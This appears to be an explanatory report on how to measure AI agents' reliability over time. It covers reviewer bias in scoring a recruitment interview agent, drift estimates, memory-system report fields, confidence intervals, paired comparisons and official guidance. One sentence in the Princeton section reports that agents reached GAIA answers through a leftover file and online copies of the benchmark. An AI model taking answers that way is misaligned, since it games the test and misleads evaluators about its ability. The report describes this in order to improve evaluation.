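Benchmarks can simulate a sequence of tasks, but not everything that happens to an agent in service. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. Their checklist covers nine areas, including the structure of the conversation, delays before the agent replies, and whether sound and picture match. The index is the average score across the nine areas. Reviewers also rate each interview from 1 to 10 and flag critical failures, such as dropped calls.

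The study treats the agent's reliability as a hidden state, which the scores reflect only imperfectly:

score = θ + γ + ε.

Here θ is the agent's true state at the time of the batch, γ is the reviewer's leniency (negative for a strict reviewer), and ε is everything specific to that interview. Reliability here means a level of quality on a checklist, not a probability of success. If the mix of reviewers changes, the average score changes even when θ doesn't.

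In an invented example, a reviewer called Ana scores 100 interviews in May and gives them an average of 80 points. In June, Ana scores 50 interviews and a new reviewer, Ben, scores another 50. Ana's average is still 80, but Ben's is 70, so the June average is 75. On a chart, the agent appears to have got five points worse.

To check whether the decline is real, the company mixes 20 recordings from May, called anchor cases, in with the new ones and has both reviewers score them. Ana gives the anchor cases 80 on average and Ben gives them 70. They scored the same recordings, so the ten-point gap must come from the reviewers. Adding ten points to Ben's scores brings the June average back to 80, which removes the apparent decline.

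Twenty anchors give only a rough correction. If the gap between Ana and Ben has a standard deviation of 10 points across recordings, the true average gap could be from about 5 to 15 points, and the corrected June average from 77.5 to 82.5.

At micro1, a new reviewer's lower scores hid an improvement. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower on the index than Reviewer A did in the same batches. In the 10 August batch, B scored 112 of 260 interviews (43%), which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. Between 9 May and 10 August, the average rose by 0.13 before correction and 0.48 after it. The raw trend was flat over the whole period. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, and A's scores alone show a clear rise, so the improvement doesn't depend on the correction.

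The gap between A and B was 1.40 standard deviations for delays but 0.13 for conversation structure, and B flagged fewer critical failures than A. A single allowance for B's strictness would therefore have corrected some areas too much and others too little. Zhang and Esposito add that a language model used as a judge needs the same treatment, because each new version is in effect a new reviewer.

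Their correction relies on both reviewers getting a similar mix of interviews within each batch and keeping the same standards. If A and B had both grown more lenient over the summer, the agent would seem to have improved when it hadn't. Anchor cases can reveal this too. If Ana gave May's recordings 80 points in May and 84 in August, she would have become four points more lenient.

Support tickets are a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about other technical problems. This agrees with the corrected scores, though not every candidate with a bad interview complains, and the mix of applicants was also changing.

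### How long an evaluation stays informative

Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly the agent's state moves when nobody has recorded a change to it. They assume that θ takes a random step up or down each week, with variance q. If P is the variance of the estimate straight after a batch of reviews, the uncertainty h weeks later is

standard deviation = √(P + qh).

They excluded the changes across micro1's three updates to the live agent and estimated q from the rest. A typical weekly step was 0.086 standard deviations of the index, so q is about 0.0074. Their published forecasts imply a P of about 0.003. After five weeks, the uncertainty is √(0.003 + 0.037), or 0.20, equal to the largest change in the index they measured around an update. By then, the company could no longer tell from its last evaluation whether a change of that size had occurred.

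The five-week figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from one week to 21, because 14 batches contain little information about how fast the index varies. The assumption of small weekly steps also fits poorly. Nearly all the unexplained movement over the five months was a single jump of about 0.34 between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, and once the model allows for that jump, its estimate of q drops to zero. The jump was an improvement, but the company's records don't explain it, and the company would have had no warning of a decline from them either. A testing schedule for another agent would need an estimate from that agent's own data.

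### Two declines and what detected them

Although the interview agent improved overall, it got worse in two episodes. The first followed an update to the live agent on 12 April, which brought a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a large change to the instructions. In the two batches after the update, the index was 0.20 standard deviations higher than in the two before, but the rate of critical failures was also 4.7 percentage points higher. The smoothed rate rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% in early May. The update would have looked like a success on the index alone, but the separate flag for critical failures showed the problem. The company's records of support tickets didn't begin until 4 May.

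The update may not have caused the rise. When a candidate reconnected during an interview, a fault in the recording system could overwrite the first part of the recording, and a reviewer would probably have marked the remainder as a failure. Nobody knows when that fault began. The critical-failure rate also started to fall in May, two months before the next logged update, so whatever brought it down is missing from the log.

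The second decline occurred in a test version that candidates never used. From mid-May, its average overall rating from reviewers fell from 8.5 out of 10 to a low of 3.9, while the nine checklist scores barely moved. One reviewer did nearly all the scoring, so a change of reviewer can't explain the decline, and ratings of the live agent stayed flat over the same weeks. The reviewer had evidently noticed something the checklist didn't cover. At the time, engineers were working on how the agent reconnects after a dropped call. That work may be related, although the decline began three weeks before the first of those changes. The problem never reached the live agent. No record shows whether the reviews prompted the engineers to act or they found the fault themselves.

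### Four causes of a changed score

A change in a live agent's score may come from the agent, its surroundings, its users or the scoring. The interview study contains likely examples of nearly all of these.

The agent changes when its owner updates the model, the instructions or the harness, as micro1 did in April. A vendor may also alter the model without the owner's knowledge and keep serving it under the same name. The agent's own accumulated work, such as notes or untidy code, also counts as a change to the agent.

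The surroundings are the tools, databases and services that the agent works with. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* shows that they can do harm just by growing. It adds tools, written procedures and specialist helper agents in stages, keeps the model the same and carries no experience forward, then retests the tasks from earlier stages. Agents built on leading models could lose tasks they had already solved, with a drop of 34.7% in the worst case. (Salesforce counts these additions as part of the harness, but in a company they may come from teams who don't think of themselves as changing the agent.)

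The interview agent's users changed considerably. Software jobs made up 17% of interviews in March and 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of the applicants to jobs posted in April and 44% in August. If some candidates are harder for the agent to interview than others, a change in the mix of candidates would change its average score even if the agent stayed the same.

The scoring changed when Reviewer B arrived, and the faulty recordings may have distorted it as well.

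An owner can separate the four by changing one at a time. In this invented example, an agent's score drops from 80 in March to 70 in June:

| Agent | Surroundings | Cases | Reviewers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | March | 80 |
| March | March | March | June | 76 |
| March | June | March | June | 75 |
| June | June | March | June | 73 |
| June | June | June | June | 70 |

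For the second row, June's reviewers rescore the agent's old work, so the four-point drop comes from the scoring. For the third row, the owner runs March's version of the agent on March's cases with today's tools, and the score drops one more point. Switching to June's version lowers it by two points, and switching to June's cases, which reflect the new mix of users, lowers it by the last three. The agent itself accounts for only two of the ten points. Making these changes in a different order could divide the points somewhat differently, for instance if the new version struggles only with the new users, and enough cases are needed to distinguish each difference from chance.

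The second row usually takes the least work to fill in, because it needs only stored outputs and some of the reviewers' time. The third can be impossible to fill in if the vendor has withdrawn the March model or nobody kept a copy of the old instructions. An interview agent's cases are also hard to repeat, because a real candidate can't sit the same interview twice and a simulated one may behave differently.

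## What a report on agent reliability should state

An owner can trace a drop in an agent's score only if someone recorded the conditions of the earlier test. For memory systems, Shao and colleagues recommend reporting eight things:

- agent and interface: the model, the memory system and how the agent searches it
- scale range: the smallest and largest histories tested
- evidence condition: whether the facts behind each answer stayed the same as the history grew
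- budget: how many memory calls a run can make and still count as a success
- reliability: the share of runs that are correct within the budget
- call burden: the 90th percentile of memory calls
- failure type: how many runs gave a wrong answer within the budget, and how many went over it
- breakdown onset: the first tested size at which reliability is below the threshold

A score can depend heavily on the call budget. On LoCoMo questions with no history added, Qwen3-8B with LiCoMemory answered 41.5% correctly, but only 7.1% within two calls. A reader who saw only the 41.5% wouldn't expect such long searches, while the 7.1% alone might suggest that the agent rarely finds the answer.

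Some failures come from the test itself, which the two failure types don't cover, so a report should state how often agents ran into problems with the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. A language model read the logs from three of these benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though not all of these obstacles caused the failure. The paper also points out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details, so a report should also state how serious the failures were.

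A report on tests over time must also state the agent's version, the number of sessions it has completed, any maintenance events, the date, and its results on a fixed set of anchor tasks. The version has to include settings such as reasoning effort, because they can change the score. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 11.5% on a hard coding test at low reasoning effort and 30.9% at maximum effort.

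Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, so even a full version name may not identify the model. The date narrows down which weights the tester used, and a different result on the anchor tasks can show that something has changed. The tester should run these tasks on a copy of the agent's memory so that the test doesn't alter the live one. The tester should also keep the tasks private, because a later model could train on published ones. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) describes a further precaution from draft US guidance, planting a unique string of text in the test and later checking whether a model has seen it.

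### A sample report

Published figures are enough to fill in most of a report on LiCoMemory with the largest model that Shao and colleagues tested:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and interface | Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, with LiCoMemory, up to 12 items per call |
| Scale range | 0 to 400 irrelevant sessions added (4,200 to 1.03 million tokens on average) |
| Evidence condition | Same evidence sessions at every size |
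| Budget | 2 memory calls, applied after the run |
| Reliability | 81.4% ± 1.7 with nothing added, 80.1% ± 1.7 with 400 sessions |
| Call burden | 90th percentile of 2 calls at 400 sessions |
| Failure type | At 400 sessions, 17.9% wrong within budget and 2.0% over budget |
| Breakdown onset | More than 400 sessions, at a threshold of 70% |
| Version | Model build Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 |
| Sessions completed | None, since each question starts from a prepared history |
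| Maintenance events | None |
| Date | Released May 2026 |
| Anchor tasks | 2,000 LongMemEval questions, one attempt each, available for reruns |

On accuracy alone, the same system would score between 81.4% and 83.3%, depending on how many of the over-budget runs ended in a right answer. HippoRAG would look like the better choice at 84.8%, and readers would see its later fall to 68.8% only in a full set of entries.

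The entries for time in use are nearly empty because this was not a test over time. Readers can see from them that the figures don't cover an agent after months of memory updates.

### How many questions and how many runs

If an agent succeeds on a share p of n questions, with one attempt at each, the 95% confidence interval extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

either side of p. At 70% success, that is 6.4 percentage points with 200 questions and 2.0 with 2,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. To show that its reliability is above 70%, an agent has to score about 76% on 200 questions, or 72% on 2,000.

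Repeating the same questions helps much less than adding new ones. Let b be the variance in success rates between tasks, and w the average variance between runs of the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average score over n tasks with T runs each as

b/n + w/(nT).

More runs per task reduce only the second term. Suppose an agent averages 70%, with b = 0.126 and w = 0.084. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives an interval of ±9.0 points. Five attempts at each of those tasks narrow it to ±7.4 points, while using the same 500 runs to attempt 500 tasks once each narrows it to ±4.0 points.

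Repeated runs on the same question aren't independent, though it's easy to treat them as if they were. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The paper prints a formula that treats all 3,200 runs as independent, which would give an interval of 1.5 points either way. The interval they report is 8.5 points either way, because 50 questions are a small sample however often the agent answers them.

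*Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) pools five runs of 50 tasks as if they were 250 separate tasks. The resulting interval is too narrow for a claim about similar tasks, which is what most readers want, though it is, if anything, too wide for a claim about those 50 tasks alone. NIST has shown, using 22 language models, that a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty can give more precise results for the wider population of questions.

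### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs are still the only way to find out whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time. Mustahsan and colleagues summarize this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = b / (b + w).

An ICC of 1 means that every run of a task has the same result, and an ICC of 0 means that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Their example is of two agents that both average 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. For pass-or-fail results with average accuracy a, the ICC also determines the chance of passing twice in a row:

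pass^2 = a² + ICC × a(1 − a).

The first agent passes twice in a row 66% of the time and the second 59%. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench imply an ICC of about 0.63.

A report should state the within-question variance, w, alongside the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, because a higher ICC doesn't always mean a more consistent agent. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.629. The chance that two runs of the same question give different results is 2w, which is about 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5, based on their figures. GPT-4o was therefore more consistent, because it nearly always failed, although Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as dramatically more consistent. GPT-4o's ICC was low only because its success rates hardly varied between questions, so w is the more useful measure here.

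In one study, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on easier GAIA levels and after about 32 on the hardest. Five runs are enough to roughly divide tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, but an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will pass all five runs 59% of the time and appear to always solve it.

### Comparing two agents

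When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tester should compare them task by task. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real scientific requests, pairs runs on the same task scored by the same judge, so neither an easy task nor a lenient judge can favor one model.

Suppose agent A solves 140 of 200 tasks and agent B solves 150. Their separate intervals overlap heavily, and treating the two samples as unrelated gives a difference of 5 points, plus or minus 8.7. The paired result depends on how many tasks only one of them solved:

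| | Only A solved | Only B solved | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 4 | 14 | 5 points, from 0.9 to 9.1 |
| Second case | 30 | 40 | 5 points, from −3.2 to 13.2 |

B is very probably better on tasks like these in the first case, but its lead in the second could easily be chance. Readers can't tell which case applies from 70% and 75% alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for each task. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't support naming a winner.

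The opposite mistake is to treat two results as equal because the interval for their difference contains zero, which *BudgetBench* (2026) warns against. For example, LiCoMemory fell from 81.4% to 80.1%, but even with 2,000 questions, an unpaired interval for the change runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of nearly four.

### Choosing the threshold before the test

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents should act and when they should hold back, fixed its criteria and thresholds before looking at the results. Breakdown onset especially needs a threshold fixed in advance. At a threshold of 70%, the onset in the sample report is more than 400 sessions. At 82% it is 0, because the system scored 81.4% with nothing added. A vendor and a competitor could each pick the figure that suited them from the same runs. They could do the same by choosing the call budget.

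The reliability threshold should depend on the agent's job. An 80% threshold may be enough if a person reviews everything the agent produces, but an agent that issues refunds unattended needs a much higher one.

Onset can also appear by chance, because Shao and colleagues calculate it from the scores without allowing for their intervals. Suppose an agent's true reliability is 72% at all five history sizes. With 200 questions at each size, it has about a 24% chance of scoring below the 70% threshold at any given size. If the five results were independent, at least one would be below the threshold about three times in four, and the report would record a false breakdown. With 2,000 questions at each size, this would happen about one time in ten. Using the same questions at every size lowers both figures, because it makes the scores rise and fall together. A tester can reduce the risk further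 by counting a breakdown only when the whole interval is below the threshold, or by repeating the test at any size where the score is below it.

"More than 400" means that the system had not broken down when the tester stopped at 400 added sessions. Someone who has three conversations a day with an assistant will pass that number in less than five months. The result also holds for only one kind of question. On LoCoMo, the system in the sample report scored below 70% from the start. A vendor could truthfully write "no breakdown up to 400 added sessions on LongMemEval, with two calls allowed", but not "scales without limit", because no finite test could show that.

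### The Princeton group's recommendations

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends running each task several times, running it under varied conditions (such as reworded requests or failing tools), and retesting at regular intervals to catch unnoticed declines. It also recommends that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they deploy an agent.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that reports give the variance between runs for each task, the worst outcomes as well as the average, and the full transcripts. Reports should also state whether a person will check the agent's work. According to the comment, 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work someone reviews but not for an agent that acts alone.

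The group's corrections show why the underlying records should be public. Four outside readers noticed a flaw in its first formula for outcome consistency, which gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five. The group also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file left in an accessible folder and through online copies of the benchmark. It has closed both routes, so a report needs to name the versions of both the test harness and the agent.

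These recommendations don't list a larger stored history among the conditions to vary, so a company could follow all of them and still miss a loss like HippoRAG's. They also don't specify how long the "regular intervals" should be, although the study of micro1's interview agent offers a way to estimate this.

### Current system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which are long documents on a new model's abilities and risks. Digital Applied reports that the scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are averages over five trials unless otherwise noted. These averages are steadier than scores from one run, but they don't show how often all five trials succeeded. Anthropic took competitors' scores from their own system cards and didn't rerun the tests, so readers can't pair the results task by task.

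The card also covers long inputs. jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* lists a score of 79.4 on a test with 1 million tokens of input, compared with 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores are useful for comparing the two models at that length. Showing how performance changes with length would require the same test at several lengths. Even then, the results would measure how well a model uses text in its input, not how well an agent searches months of stored sessions.

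### Official guidance

US guidance on this is voluntary. In January 2026 NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. According to the Princeton comment, the draft suggests publishing results for each question as well as totals, tracking results over time and qualifying claims. The draft treats the number of attempts per question as a setting that trades cost against certainty, but Princeton argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement. The draft also covers budgets, and DCOD cites its example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens so that no system can win by using unlimited computing power.

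In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, released a best-practice document that does not cover agent evaluations. It notes that these evaluations raise additional questions, including about reliability, and refers readers to the NIST draft, METR, and Rabanser and colleagues.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate job candidates, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure. The article doesn't specify how many test runs are needed or when to test again. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028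 for AI built into regulated products. Providers should check which dates are now in force.

### The case for a single score

A single score is easy to produce, and anyone can use it to rank agents. Rabanser and colleagues criticize the use of single scores but concede that average success gives developers a clear target to improve. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organizations that are short of time, expertise or money. A report with thirteen fields also lets a vendor choose the most flattering number to advertise.

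There is also evidence that a single accuracy score often ranks agents in roughly the right order of reliability. Across the 15 agents in the Princeton group's table, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the reliability score includes a confidence measure that tends to favor more accurate agents. Still, the most accurate agent was the third most reliable, with a reliability score of 0.85 against 0.87 for the best.

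Comparability is a weaker argument than it seems, because part of any difference between scores from different harnesses could come from the harness. Kapoor and colleagues found that, before their project, only two of their nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models they studied in the same harness.

A single score is reasonable for a first selection from dozens of agents. It works less well for a final choice between two memory systems, because their ranking can reverse as the stored history grows. A company that wants one number could at least measure it under the conditions it expects, such as a year of stored history instead of an empty memory.

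### What fuller testing costs

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run. Five history sizes with three attempts at each multiply the number of runs by 15. Repeating their whole project that way would take about 326,000 runs and cost $600,000, but a company choosing an agent needs only a small part of it:

| Design | Runs | Cost at $1.84 per run |
|---|---|---|
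| 200 tasks, one size, one attempt | 200 | $370 |
| 200 tasks, five sizes, three attempts | 3,000 | $5,500 |
| 2,000 tasks, five sizes, three attempts | 30,000 | $55,000 |
| 200 tasks, three sizes, one attempt, plus two more attempts at 50 of the tasks at the smallest and largest sizes | 800 | $1,500 |

These figures are rough and use September 2025 prices. A single run of one agent cost an average of $13 on the cheapest of the nine benchmarks and over $450 on the most expensive, so 15 times as many runs would cost about $200 or $6,750. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

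Memory tests have an additional cost because the system has to process each history before the agent can search it. In the added-history protocol, the five histories for one question contain about 2.6 million tokens, or 516 million for 200 questions. If a language model reads them all once to build the memory, the input alone costs about $50 at the price Kapoor and colleagues list for Gemini 2.0 Flash and $7,700 at the price they list for Claude Opus 4.1. Repeated attempts can reuse the stored memory, so they add less to the cost than extra history sizes do.

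The last design in the table saves money in both ways. Testing at 0, 100 and 400 added sessions halves the text to process, and would have detected HippoRAG's loss, most of which came by 100 sessions. The tester can add the other sizes if the results at 100 and 400 differ. Two hundred questions are also enough to detect a loss that large, though not to establish a drop of two or three points. If an agent began to fail 20% of the questions as history grew, and began to answer another 4% correctly, the paired confidence interval around the 16-point drop would run from about 10 to 22 points. *BudgetBench* suggests 30 to 50 questions per kind of task for a coarse comparison and at least 100 for a published ranking.

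Once the agent is in service, running 200 anchor tasks once would cost about $370 at the same rate. If the result changed on 15% of the tasks between two runs, the owner could detect a net drop of more than about five points.
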